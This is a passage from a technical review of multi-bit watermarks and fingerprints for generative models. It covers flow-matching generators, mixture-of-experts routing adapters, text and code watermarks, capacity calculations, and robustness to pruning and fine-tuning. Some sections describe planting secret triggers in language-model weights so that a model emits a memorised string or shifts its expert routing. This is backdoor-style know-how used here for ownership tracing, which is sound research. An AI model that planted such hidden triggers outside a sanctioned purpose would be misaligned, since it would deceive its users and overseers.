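Longer messages did not visibly reduce quality. The ratio stayed between 1.04 and 1.05 because every codeword has the same total energy, and the signal was about 1.9% of the clean velocity's size at both 64 and 128 bits. Wang kept the intended strength at 1.5 throughout, so the experiment does not test whether a stronger signal would make the longer messages easier to recover, or how much it would reduce quality.

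### Bits with the wrong sign

Part of the decline was expected because a fixed total energy was split among more bits. Each bit of a 96-bit message has 82% of the amplitude it would have in a 64-bit message, and each bit of a 128-bit message has 71%. If the disturbance in each direction, whether from query noise or training, is normally distributed with the same spread at all three lengths, the 64-bit accuracy implies bit accuracies of 99.4% at 96 bits and 98.6% at 128 bits. Message recovery would then be 57% and 16%, but the measured recovery was 16% and 1%.

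The disturbance therefore seems to have grown by roughly a fifth as the number of bits increased. This estimate is shaky because the 64-bit accuracy depends on only about 13 wrong bits among 12,800, most of them in one copy. But query noise is unlikely to explain even those errors, because at the measured signal strength, the signal for each of the 64 bits should be more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise.

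Wang examined this by varying the number of queries. The test gives each bit a score that is positive if the bit is read correctly and negative if it is not. With more queries, the test recovered the 64-bit messages almost completely. At 96 and 128 bits, some scores settled below zero because the model had learned those bits with the wrong sign.

For such a copy, more queries can even reduce the chance of a correct reading. If a bit's score should be positive but the learned score lies one standard deviation of the noise below zero at 4,096 queries, noise makes it positive in 16% of readings. With 16,384 queries, the noise is half as large, so the score lies two standard deviations below zero and the bit is read correctly only 2.3% of the time. A bit equally far above zero improves from 84% to 97.7%. With unlimited queries, the detector would read each copy correctly either every time or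 never. The 96-bit copy with 24 successes out of 40 could fall into either group.

The source of the wrong signs is less clear, but the error left by embedding is a more likely cause than the clean model's average response, which these scores include. For a perfectly trained clean model, that response would be zero if the queries lie on the straight lines between noise and pictures that the model was trained on. The average velocity would then be the same at every time t, and multiplying it by a sine that averages to zero gives an average of zero.

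The training method may have contributed to the collapse above 64 bits. Wang ran the length experiment with LoRA, which changed the velocity field by about 12% of the clean velocity's size, against 6.6% in the main 32-bit models, where all the weights were trained. The amount of signal was nearly the same, so LoRA left much more unintended change in the model, and some of it probably fell in the secret directions. Nobody has yet repeated the 96- and 128-bit tests with full retraining, so the collapse may be due as much to LoRA as to flow-matching models.

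### How much information the wrong bits leave

A reading with four wrong bits among 128 identifies no message exactly, but it still excludes nearly all of them. With p as the share of wrong signs, the binary-channel formula L(1 − H(p)) turns this into a number:

| Signs written | Share of wrong signs | Message recovery without a code | Information in the signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.10% | 93.5% | 63 bits |
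| 96 | 1.82% | 16.0% | 83 bits |
| 128 | 2.93% | 1.0% | 104 bits |

The information keeps rising as signs are added, even though complete messages are recovered far less often. Every 32 additional signs add about 20 bits, which an ideal error-correcting code could in principle use.

These figures are calculated from the published bit accuracies, not measured. They hold only if the signs flip independently and equally often for 0s and 1s, and the decoder uses only the signs of the scores. A coded message must also be as easy to embed as an uncoded one, which is plausible because training uses only a pattern of signs in either case.

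The formula also uses one error rate for all bits and copies. If some positions are weaker than others and the decoder knows which, the signs carry more information than the formula gives, because a reliable sign gains more than an unreliable one loses. Differences between copies are a problem, though, because the owner has to choose the code before knowing a copy's error rate. At 128 bits, accuracy across the five copies had a standard deviation of 1.27 percentage points. A copy one standard deviation below average would have 4.2% wrong signs and carry 96 bits instead of 104. At that error rate, the BCH code considered earlier, with 64 message bits in 127 signs, would fail on about 2% of readings, compared with less than 0.2% at the average rate.

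Capacity also assumes very long codes. With only 128 signs, the number of errors varies a lot from one reading to the next, and the code needs spare redundancy for the unlucky ones. *Channel coding rate in the finite blocklength regime* shows that the best rate falls below capacity by an amount proportional to 1/√n for a code of n symbols, and that good approximations are available for codes as short as 100 symbols. For the binary symmetric channel, *The Log-Volume of Optimal Codes for Memoryless Channels* (2013) gives the number of message bits, up to a small constant, as

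n C − t √(n V) + ½ log₂ n

Here C is the capacity per sign, 1 − H(p), and t depends on the failure rate the owner accepts (2.33 for a failure rate of 1%). V is the *dispersion*, which measures how much the information varies between signs read correctly and signs read wrongly. *Channel dichotomies* (2026) gives V = p(1 − p)[log₂((1 − p)/p)]² for this channel.

For the 128-sign models, V is 0.73, and the formula gives 104 − 22 + 3.5, or about 85 bits. For the 96-sign models, it gives about 69 bits. The formula is less reliable for 64 signs because errors are so rare, but an ordinary Hamming code would do nearly as well as possible. It puts 57 message bits into 63 signs, corrects one wrong sign, and would succeed in 99.8% of readings. Even after this deduction, the usable length still grows with the number of signs, from 57 to 69 to 85 bits.

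Practical codes of this size come close to such limits. *Efficient Error-Correcting Codes in the Short Blocklength Regime* (Coşkun, Durisi and colleagues, 2018) compared short codes on a channel with Gaussian noise. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a BCH code with 64 message bits in 128 signs needed at most about 2% more signal energy (0.1 decibels) than the estimated optimum.

The decoder in that test uses the size of each score as well as its sign. It ranks the 128 scores by size, takes the signs of the 64 largest that together determine a codeword, and computes the other 64 signs from them. It repeats this with every combination of up to four of the first 64 signs flipped, and keeps the codeword that best fits all the scores. It therefore checks about 680,000 candidates instead of 2^64.

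Such a decoder could suit the marked generators if bits with the wrong sign tend to have small scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, then at a 3% error rate the average score of a wrong-signed bit would be only about a fifth as large as the intended signal, and the decoder would treat that bit as doubtful. Wang did not publish the individual scores, so this remains to be checked.

### One sine wave or four

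Room for check bits could come from extra waveforms as well as extra secret directions. The signal varies over time, so a single direction could in principle carry several signs, each on a different waveform. Sines with one, two, three and four cycles between t = 0 and t = 1 are uncorrelated with each other, so a detector could separate them by multiplying the signal by each in turn. With four waveforms, 128 directions would have room for 512 signs.

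This works only if training can write the more complicated waveforms into the model. Wang tested this on the CIFAR-10 model with three keys, encoding four bits as signs in four directions, one bit per direction. In the first version, all four bits used the same single sine. In the second, each bit had its own frequency. In the third, each bit had one full sine wave squeezed into its own quarter of the time interval. All three versions used the same total energy, training data and number of training steps. The signal error below is the energy of the model's deviation from its target in the secret directions, as a share of the intended signal's energy. The image error is the energy of the difference from the clean model's pictures, as a share of those pictures' energy.

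| Waveform | Signal error after 100 steps | Signal error after 1,000 steps | Image error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sine | 4.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Four frequencies | 22.0% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Four time windows | 60.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% |

The detector recovered every message in all three versions, even after 100 steps, but four-bit messages are very easy to recover. The single sine was the most accurate and damaged the pictures least. A slow, smooth change over time is probably easier for the model to learn than a fast one or one confined to a short window.

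The extra waveforms made no room for more bits in this test because each direction carried only one sign. Wang did not try putting several signs in one direction. Using four frequencies might still be worth the larger error when an owner has too few directions. It looks risky for long messages, because the extra frequencies quadrupled the signal error, and the 96- and 128-bit copies failed because of errors left by training.

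## What experiments on language models, code and images report

Several groups have tried to read multi-bit messages from the text, code or images that ordinary services return. Some of their marks are in the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes them. Others are added by the sampling software or by a program that edits the text afterwards, so they would not help the owner of the 1,000 licensed copies. Marks of the second kind are still relevant because researchers have measured them more thoroughly and the same arithmetic applies.

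### A memorised string

The simplest way to store a message in a language model is to make the model memorise an answer. *CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) did this with three models that write code. The trigger consists of random capital letters, digits, lowercase letters, punctuation and spaces, always in that order, followed by a fixed instruction. The marked model answers with a nonsense string, "giwhabbfne" in the main tests. Each user's copy would get its own string, and the owner would look up the reply in a list of users.

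The training data contains 10 triggers, 10 to 25 random strings that break the rule, and 50 ordinary coding tasks. The model must give its normal reply to the random strings. Training changes only 300 to 450 parameters per layer, to protect the model's other abilities.

Every user's model has the same triggers but a different reply, so the reply can identify the user. The marked models gave the prearranged string every time, and strings of 5 and 15 characters worked as well as strings of 10. Zhang and colleagues report these lengths in bits, but the figures are counts of characters. Ten random lowercase letters carry 47 bits, and three letters would be enough to give each of 1,000 firms its own string.

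A 100% success rate here means that a model repeated a string the experimenters had chosen. They did not mark many copies with different strings and try to tell them apart. A message that is always the same has zero entropy, so the experiment can't show how many bits a reading reveals. We can only infer that the scheme probably works for 1,000 firms, because it would be surprising if a model could memorise one nonsense string and not another.

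Longer strings reduced quality only slightly. Zhang and colleagues used a coding benchmark with four scores, which allow the model 1, 5, 10 or 25 attempts per problem, and added up the losses across the four. The largest total for any model and length was 19.6 percentage points, or about 5 points per score, and most totals were far smaller. With randomly selected parameters, the average loss at 15 characters was about one point per score. Wang's random codebooks gave similar results.

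### A codeword assembled from ready-made parts

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that a language model's weights can carry a long message. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them, for example 8 out of 64. The watermark influences which experts the router chooses.

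A licensee's codeword has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, so there are 4^16 possible codewords, which carry 32 bits. Each position has its own secret trigger, a rare sequence of characters at the start of the prompt. Each symbol at each position has a reserved expert and an *adapter*, a small addition to the weights that come before the router. When the trigger for position 7 appears, the adapter for that position pushes the router towards the expert reserved for its symbol. Using a different expert slightly changes the probabilities of the next tokens, which a customer can observe from outside.

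The owner trains the 64 adapters once and then merges 16 of them into each copy. For the smallest model, OLMoE, training took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, and merging took 0.6 seconds per copy on a desktop computer. At that merging speed, the owner could mark all 1,000 firms' copies in ten minutes.

Black-box reading is also possible because copies are easy to make, so the owner can build any candidate copy on demand. The detector sends each trigger with eight different prompts, collects replies of up to 32 tokens, and looks for the candidate copy most likely to have produced them. There are 4.3 billion candidates, too many to try, so the detector picks the best symbol for each position separately, then goes through the positions again and changes one symbol at a time as long as the fit improves.

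Liu and colleagues tested 16 copies of each of five models, with prompts from three text collections. They recovered the complete codeword in 234 of 240 readings using 128 text replies per reading, and in 239 with 256 queries to a service that also reveals the probabilities of the first token. The published accuracies imply six wrong symbols among the 3,840 in the text-reply test, so each of the six failed readings had one wrong symbol.

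Recovery was reliable in these experiments, but the conditions were favourable. The test service always returned the most likely token, whereas many real services sample. The candidate copies must also receive the same prompt as the suspect model, and a service may add hidden instructions to that prompt. Liu and colleagues varied these instructions only in tests that inspected the routing directly.

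The 16 adapters in a copy can interfere with each other. In tests that read the routing of 50 OLMoE copies, training each adapter in isolation reduced symbol accuracy from 100% to 96%, and only 25 of the 50 codewords could be recovered in full. If symbol errors were independent, about 26 would be expected (50 × 0.96^16). The standard method therefore trains the adapters in random combinations half of the time, which allowed all 50 codewords to be recovered.

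On average, the marked models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. Some losses were larger than average. The model Moonlight, for example, fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test, a drop that an owner selling a coding assistant would probably not accept.

### How many positions fit

Symbols in the same layer cannot share experts, because the detector could not tell them apart. This limits the length of the codeword. Suppose a layer has N experts, the owner leaves out the n busiest to protect normal use, and each of q symbols needs s experts. The layer then has room for ⌊(N − n)/(q s)⌋ positions, and the maximum codeword length is this number times the number of marked layers.

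OLMoE has 64 experts per layer. Leaving out 16 gives 48, enough for 12 positions with four symbols each. Four marked layers therefore hold 48 positions, or 96 bits. With sixteen symbols per position, the same four layers would hold only 12 positions, or 48 bits. Three symbols per position give the highest capacity, about 101 bits.

This scheme puts small orthogonal codes in separate blocks, like the arrangement described earlier, but uses experts instead of directions. Liu and colleagues read up to 64 bits without error when they could inspect the weights or the routing. When they read from text alone, they tested only 32 bits.

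### What combined copies reveal

If several licensees average the weights of their copies to try to blur all the marks, the result is still a recognisable mixture. For example, if three firms have the symbols 0, 0 and 2 at some position, the combined model contains two thirds of the adapter for 0 and one third of the adapter for 2. An owner who obtains the weights can estimate these shares and look for a group of licensees whose codewords would produce them at every position.

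Two groups with the same symbol counts at every position produce identical weights, so no method can tell them apart. A group of c firms can produce at most (c+3 choose 3) different counts at a position with four symbols. To tell all groups of c firms apart using k positions, the number of possible groups must not exceed (c+3 choose 3)^k. For 1,000 firms and 16 positions, this condition fails for groups of more than 32.

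In practice, the owner can no longer identify every member even in smaller groups. The table gives the largest tested group in which Liu and colleagues identified every member in every trial.

| Positions (four symbols each) | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | none |
| 16 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 | 64 | 16 | 8 |

So in the licensing case, the owner could trace a group of up to eight firms. All these tests required access to the weights. Nobody has shown that a detector can trace combined copies from their text replies, where each adapter's influence would be weaker.

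Protection against combined copies also reduces the number of bits a message can carry. Liu and colleagues issue codewords from a *Tardos code*, a random codebook designed for tracing groups. For each position, the owner draws unequal probabilities for the four symbols, then uses them to draw every licensee's symbol. With the published settings, a codeword has an average entropy of about 20 bits instead of 32, and two licensees' codewords match at half of the positions on average.

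Among 1,000 firms, about 120 pairs would differ in only one symbol. Six of the 240 text readings had one misread symbol, and such an error could identify the wrong firm in one of these pairs. A uniformly random list of 1,000 codewords would usually have at least three differences between every two codewords, enough to correct one error, but it lacks the protection that the Tardos code is meant to provide. An owner who expects to read copies only through a service may prefer the uniform list.

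### Messages in generated text

*ArcMark* reports the most detailed measurements for messages in sampled text. Early tests covered 3, 8 and 16 bits, and later ones up to 32. ArcMark's lead over other schemes grew with message length. The table shows how often the decoder recovered a complete 16-bit message, with 1,000 trials per entry. BiMark is an earlier distortion-free scheme that uses each token to encode a single message bit.

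| Tokens | ArcMark, Llama3-8B | BiMark, Llama3-8B | ArcMark, Qwen3-8B | BiMark, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 59.8% | 15.3% | 46.6% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 90.3% | 53.0% | 80.5% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 97.0% | 85.6% | 91.6% | 73.7% |
| 300 | 97.6% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 83.1% |

ArcMark does better on short texts because every token depends on the whole message and so helps the decoder choose between complete messages. When the decoder picks the wrong message, about half of the bits are still right by chance, so a recovery rate of 59.8% corresponds to a bit accuracy of about 80%. A scheme with the same bit accuracy but independent errors would recover only about 3% of 16-bit messages.

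The recovery rate levels off below 100%. On Llama3-8B it was 97.7% at 250 tokens and 97.6% at 300. If tokens were independent, errors should keep falling exponentially as the text gets longer. Some texts are probably so predictable or repetitive that additional tokens carry almost no information, and fixing this would take a different prompt rather than a longer answer.

Ordinary text still has a lot of unused capacity. Unmarked Llama3-8B text of 100 tokens had a perplexity of 5.77, or roughly 2.5 bits of entropy per token. At that entropy, the limit L/h would allow a 16-bit message in about seven tokens if the decoder had access to the model's probabilities. ArcMark's decoder doesn't have access to them, and it needed 100 tokens to reach 90%.

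Editing the text lowers recovery much as shortening it does. Machine-translating about 30% of the text into French and back reduced recovery from 90.3% to 50.7% at 100 tokens, but only from 97.6% to 90.4% at 300 tokens.

The loss of quality is small but perhaps not zero. ArcMark's 300-token texts had a perplexity of 5.16, against 5.37 for unmarked text, and sampling errors of about 0.06 are too small to explain the gap easily. The distortion-free rule holds on average over fresh shared randomness, but a repeated phrase reuses the old randomness, which might make repetitions slightly more likely. On question answering and programming tests, results with and without the watermark differed by no more than about one to one and a half standard errors.

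SynthID has the widest industrial use of the text watermarks that *ArcMark* discusses. *ArcMark* classifies it as a zero-bit method, so it has no message length or recovery rate to compare with these.

### Looking up the nearest codeword

Biasing the model's choices more strongly makes a longer message readable in less text. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) turn a 24-bit message into a codeword of 127 or 200 bits and write one codeword bit per token. The key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into two halves, one for each bit value. The sampler makes every token in the current bit's half about 400 times more probable relative to the other half, then takes the most likely token. The decoder notes which half each token came from and searches all 16.8 million codewords for the nearest one, which takes about 4 milliseconds with 127-bit codewords.

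With Llama 2 7B, the decoder recovered 99.3% of 24-bit messages from 127 tokens. MPAC recovered 30.4% of 24-bit messages from 200 tokens.

Chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, are harder to mark. They often give one token such a high probability that even a factor of 400 doesn't change the outcome. About 6% of the codeword bits were wrong in the ordinary models, but more than 14% were wrong in the chat models. For one chat model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, recovery from 127 tokens was 90.2%.

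On the same model, a BCH code of the same length recovered only 56.5%, even though it can correct any 21 wrong bits. The random codebook guarantees correction of only 17, since its closest codewords differ in 35 places. A typical text has about 20 errors, so the BCH code should do better. Janas and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the codes, but the decoders probably matter more. The usual BCH decoder fails beyond 21 errors. A search for the nearest codeword often succeeds with well over the guaranteed number of errors, because few wrong codewords are as close to the correct one as the minimum distance allows.

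The search also limits how long the message can be. A codebook for 24 bits takes about 256 megabytes. One for 32 bits would take about 64 gigabytes, and the decoder would have to search all of it for every text. The BCH version avoids this search and recovered 91.1% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens of Llama 2 text.

A single inserted word shifts all later bits, so comparing messages position by position fails. Janas and colleagues therefore recommend searching by *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. This method still recovered nearly 60% of 20-bit messages in 200 tokens after random insertions equal to 10% of the text. But it tolerates fewer ordinary errors. On unedited text from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it recovered 61.6% of messages, compared with 90.2% for position-by-position comparison.

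Unlike ArcMark, this scheme is not designed to preserve the model's probabilities. It raises perplexity, although an AI judge rated watermarked and unwatermarked reviews and posts about equally.

### Votes from variable names

One wrong symbol can break a program, which limits the choice of tokens in source code, but programmers can write the same thing in several ways. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) uses these alternatives to watermark finished Python files. A variable's name can follow four styles, such as num_val or NumVal, so it carries two bits. Each occurrence of an expression from one of eight equivalent pairs, such as a < b and b > a, carries one bit.

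The shortest version of the code adds eight check bits to the 24-bit message, making 32 bits. A key scatters these bits over all the usable places in the file, and each bit's value is decided by a vote among the places that carry it. A file with 42 usable places has 1.3 votes per bit on average, and one with 137 has 4.3. Repetition helps because each additional place adds a symbol without weakening the others. Voting handles scattered changes, and the check bits help when an edit destroys many places of one type.

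Choi and colleagues recovered the message from all 1,750 unedited files, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Recovery was 97.6% after they renamed eight variables per file, and 94.1% after random changes to 10% of the places. If another language model rewrites the program from scratch, the new code keeps none of these choices, so the message is lost.

The edited program behaves the same as before, but a line such as "0 == NumVal % i" looks odd to a programmer. Short functions also have too few places to make such edits. The method marks a file rather than a model, so it would suit an owner who serves code to customers and wants to trace the files later.

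### The results on one scale

Recovery rates for messages of different lengths are hard to compare directly. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts them into bits. If a decoder recovers a message of L equally likely bits with probability P, the reading reveals at least about

P L − H(P)

bits, with the same function H as in the binary channel's capacity. The first term counts the messages that come out right, and the second subtracts the uncertainty about whether a given reading is one of them.

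| Mark | Bits sent | One reading uses | Messages recovered | Bits revealed, at least | Quality cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, in the weights | 32 | 128 queries, up to 4,096 tokens | 97.5% | 31.0 | 3% of benchmark accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, in the weights | 5 to 15 characters | up to 10 queries | 100%, for chosen strings | not measured | up to 5 points on coding tests |
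| *ArcMark*, Llama3-8B | 16 | 100 tokens | 90.3% | 14.0 | very small |
| *ArcMark*, Llama3-8B | 16 | 300 tokens | 97.6% | 15.5 | very small |
| Janas and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 24 | 127 tokens | 99.3% | 23.8 | higher perplexity |
| Janas and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 24 | 127 tokens | 90.2% | 21.2 | higher perplexity |
| MPAC, Llama 2 7B | 24 | 200 tokens | 30.4% | 6.4 | distorts token probabilities |
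| Choi and colleagues, Python files | 24 | one file | 100% | 24.0 | unusual coding style |

Only the first two rows describe the kind of mark the licensing case needs, and only the first row shows that a detector can tell many messages apart. That detector reads up to 4,096 tokens for 31 bits, about 25 times as many tokens per bit as the codebook search on Llama 2 text. The owner can afford this because 128 queries to a commercial service cost very little.

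MPAC's figure of 24 bits mainly reflects the length of its message. The 6 bits in the fifth column may be too low, however, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which a failed reading reveals nothing. If MPAC's errors were independent, a recovery rate of 30.4% would mean that 95% of individual bits were read correctly, and the reading would reveal about 17 bits. The gap between the two estimates depends entirely on how the errors are distributed, which a recovery rate alone does not show.

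### Capacity from measured bit accuracy

Experiments on image watermarks usually report a message length and a bit accuracy. Ranking schemes by length alone can be misleading, because the information they carry also depends on the error rate. Suppose one scheme writes 100 bits with 2% errors and another writes 256 bits with 25% errors. If the errors are independent, the binary-channel formula gives 86 bits for the first scheme and 48 for the second.

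Gesny and Giboulot, whose capacity measurements for VideoSeal appeared earlier, compared image schemes in this way. The same conversion works for a model's velocities or for text, as long as the detector outputs a string of bits with a known error rate. The table gives all results per 100 written bits. VideoSeal's error rates are calculated from its measured capacities, and the other capacities are calculated from measured error rates.

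| Mark | Share of wrong bits | Capacity per 100 written bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoSeal, untouched images | 2% | 85 |
| Wang's 128-bit messages | 3% | 81 |
| Codebook search, ordinary language models | 6% | 67 |
| Codebook search, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 16% | 37 |
| VideoSeal, cropped images | 24% | 21 |

The codebook search works well because it stays far below these limits, whereas Wang's 128-bit messages left no such margin. The search's 127 written bits could carry about 85 message bits in an ordinary model and 47 in the chat model, but they carry only 24.

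Capacity doesn't measure how much each written bit reduces the output's quality. It also depends on how the output has been changed since the owner marked it, so a single figure for untouched images would overstate how many bits an owner can read from pictures found online.

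## How much of the message survives when the model is changed or copied

The experiments above used flow-matching copies exactly as the owner had marked them. If a licensee alters a copy or a thief imitates it, the noise depends on what that person does, so no fixed error rate describes it. Information theorists treat this as a game in which the owner chooses a code, and an opponent then chooses the change that destroys the most information without damaging the product beyond a set limit.

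### A contest with two budgets

*Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) introduced the idea of information hiding as a game between a hider and an attacker. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) developed it into a theory of capacity. The hider may distort the original, such as a picture, by at most D₁, and the attacker may distort the marked version by at most D₂. The *hiding capacity* is the highest message rate the hider can guarantee against the best attack.

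Moulin and Wang (2004), in *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information*, give a general formula. When the decoder does not have the original, it reduces to

C = max over codes, min over attacks, of [ I(U; Y) − I(U; S) ]

This is the Gel'fand–Pinsker formula with a minimum added. The original is the state S, and Y is what the decoder receives after the attack. The owner has to choose a method before the opponent chooses an attack, because the method becomes public once it is in use. The opponent therefore knows everything except the key, while the owner has to design the decoder without knowing which attack to expect.

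Moulin and O'Sullivan show that finding the best attack is a lossy compression problem. As in compression, the attacker tries to discard as much information as possible while keeping the damage within a limit.

*The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, first presented in 2000, calculates the capacity when the original follows a bell curve. If the opponent can only add noise, the capacity is Costa's ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), which is half a bit per value for equal budgets. An opponent who may alter the marked version in any way can reduce the capacity further. Cohen and Lapidoth's formula gives 0.43 bits when the original's variance is four times each budget and 0.496 bits when it is 100 times each budget, so the difference matters only when the changes are large compared with the original.

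They also found that the capacity is zero if the budgets apply only on average. The opponent can then erase the signal in a fixed share of cases and leave the others alone, and a longer code does not reduce that share. A limit on lost performance is therefore useful only if it applies to each suspect model separately.

### The definition for neural networks

Li and colleagues carried the contest over to neural networks in 2024:

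C(δ, L) = min over θ, max over p(m), of I(m; m̂)

Here m is the L-bit message and m̂ is the message the detector reads. The opponent chooses θ, any change to the marked model's weights that lowers the model's performance by at most δ. The owner chooses p(m), the probability of each message.

This differs from the older theory in two ways. The embedding method is fixed, so C(δ, L) describes one scheme and not the best possible one. The owner also chooses p(m) after the attack instead of before it. That can only favour the owner, but it makes no difference if errors are equally frequent for 0s and 1s, because equally likely messages are then the best choice against every attack.

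Because nobody can search through all possible changes to a network, Li and colleagues run a real attack step by step. At each step they record the performance loss δ and the share e of wrong bits, and estimate the capacity as L(1 − H(e)).

An owner can use the estimate to decide how much redundancy to add. If the identity has J bits and the owner writes it as L bits, the model's performance drops by F(L). To stop the detector from recovering the identity, the opponent has to push the capacity down to J, which lowers performance further. The owner chooses a total loss Δ large enough that a copy with that loss is not worth protecting, and then needs the smallest L for which the two losses add up to at least Δ. Any copy that has lost its mark is then worse than the clean model by at least Δ.

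### A 1,024-bit identity in an image classifier

Li and colleagues tested six schemes on ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The model was small even then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The identity had 1,024 bits, the size of a standard digital signature. The opponent used a tenth of the training data and the owner's key to overwrite the original message with a random one. The table shows how many bits the owner had to write.

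| Scheme | What the detector reads | Δ = 1% | Δ = 2% | Δ = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uchida | Weights | 1,600 | 2,100 | 3,600 |
| STDM | Weights | 3,900 | at least 8,192 | at least 8,192 |
| MTLSign | Hidden neurons | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Content | Labels of pictures with an added pattern | 1,500 | 1,900 | 4,100 |
| Exponential weighting | Labels of ordinary training pictures | 1,800 | 2,800 | 5,000 |
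| Frontier stitching | Labels of pictures near a class boundary | 1,450 | 1,850 | 2,800 |

Only the last three are black-box schemes. Each of their triggers carries three bits, so Content needs about 500 triggers at 1% and nearly 1,400 at 3%. Solving J = L(1 − H(e)) for e, the share of wrong bits, shows that it rises from about 6% to 21%. Embedding caused a comparatively small loss of accuracy, 0.13 and 0.36 percentage points.

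The licensing example needs only ten bits. At the same error rates, the earlier formula for short codes gives roughly 30 written bits (10 triggers) at 1% and 100 (33 triggers) at 3%. This assumes that an attack damages short messages at the same rate as long ones, which Li and colleagues did not test.

The key makes a large difference. Li and colleagues also calculate what happens if the opponent does not have it and cannot tell triggers from ordinary pictures. Any loss of accuracy then affects triggers and other pictures equally. With B classes, a loss of δ produces a bit error rate of

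e = (B / (B − 1)) × δ/2

For ten classes and a loss of three points, this is 1.7%, and fewer than 1,200 written bits would be enough. Exponential weighting, which uses triggers of this kind, needed about 5,000 bits against an opponent with the key. The definition of C(δ, L) covers this opponent because θ may be any change, including one that nobody would find without the key.

### How far to trust the estimate

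Li and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound on the capacity, since a better attack might cause more errors than the one they tried. For all six schemes, the estimate fell when the opponent had 20% or 30% of the training data instead of 10%, so an owner who tests only a weak attack will add too little redundancy.

Li and colleagues derive the formula L(1 − H(e)) by adding up the capacities of L separate channels, which is correct only if the bits fail independently. Suppose an attack flips all 50 bits of a message together one time in ten and otherwise flips none. Each bit has an error rate of 10%, so the formula gives 26.6 bits. But the only uncertainty is whether the flip happened, which amounts to 0.47 bits, so the reading carries 49.5 bits of information.

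After reading the message, the detector is uncertain only about which bits are wrong. For a given error rate, the entropy of the error pattern is largest when the errors are independent. So if all messages are equally likely, dependent errors leave at least as much information as the formula gives. Errors in a trigger scheme are likely to be dependent because one wrong label can corrupt three bits at once.

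A weak attack makes the estimate too high. Dependent errors make it too low, so it is an upper bound only when the errors are independent.

No later paper appears to have tested or corrected the bound for neural networks. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) still defines capacity as the number of embedded bits and lists robustness as a separate property. For generated images, however, *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) measures how much noise altering an image adds to the detector's scores, then uses Shannon capacity to summarise how much noise the system can withstand. This separates the damage from the alteration from the quality of the error-correcting code, whereas a plain recovery rate combines the two.

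### A hundred readings with varied keys

Li and colleagues also try to recover more of the message from an altered model by reading the message many times. An opponent who wants to keep the model useful will stop altering it as soon as the mark fails, so many of the wrong bits should be only just wrong, and slightly different readings might get them right. Someone with access to the weights could get those readings by making small random changes to the weights. For black-box reading, they train a small network to vary the triggers in a way that imitates the effect of such changes on the reading. The detector reads the message with 100 varied keys and takes a majority vote on each bit.

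This reduced the required length in all six schemes. For Content at Δ = 3%, the length fell from 4,100 to 2,500 written bits, and the loss from embedding fell from 0.36 to 0.28 points. In a second version, the owner also trains the model to respond correctly to varied keys. This reduced the length further, to 2,100 bits, but raised the loss to 0.38 points, more than without the repeated readings. Li and colleagues recommend the first version.

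A 2,500-bit message needs about 830 triggers, so repeating the reading for 100 rounds takes about 83,000 queries. Reading the longer message once takes about 1,400.

Li and colleagues misleadingly describe this as breaking the capacity bottleneck. One hundred rounds use the channel 100 times, so the rate falls from J bits per round to J/100, as they acknowledge, and Shannon's limit still holds. All the rounds also query the same altered model, and no calculation on its replies can yield more information about the message than its weights still contain.

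A better detector produces the improvement by recovering information that a single reading misses. Li and colleagues state that L/C(δ, L) rounds are enough to recover any message of up to L bits, but this would require new, independent errors in every round. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) reports a similar limit for one family of image marks. It identifies three causes of failure that take effect before the detector reads the picture, and further training of the detector does not remove them.

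### Flow-matching models after pruning, rounding and fine-tuning

Wang tested altered copies of the CIFAR-10 generator with five 5-bit messages in an orthogonal code and five 32-bit messages in a hypercube code. The owner had trained all the generator's weights to embed the messages. The last column uses L(1 − H(p)) to convert the bit accuracy of the 32-bit messages into bits of information, assuming that errors are independent.

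| Change to the model | 5-bit messages recovered | 32-bit messages recovered | Bit accuracy (32 bits) | Quality ratio (32 bits) | Bits of information left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.01 | 32 |
| 25% pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.01 | 32 |
| 50% pruning | 10% | 0% | 62.2% | 1.86 | 1 |
| 4-bit rounding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.16 | 32 |
| 2-bit rounding | 0% | 0% | 50.7% | 3.78 | 0 |
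| Light fine-tuning | 100% | 12% | 94.9% | 0.99 | 23 |
| Stronger fine-tuning | 77% | 0% | 71.3% | 0.97 | 4 |

Compression destroyed the mark only when it also ruined the pictures, so an opponent gains little from it. Fine-tuning is a greater danger. Both versions of this attack continued ordinary training on clean data for 1,000 steps, and the stronger one used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high. The pictures improved slightly, so an opponent could use the attack even if no loss of quality were allowed. Under that limit, the capacity of the 32-bit scheme is therefore about 4 bits or less, if the errors are independent.

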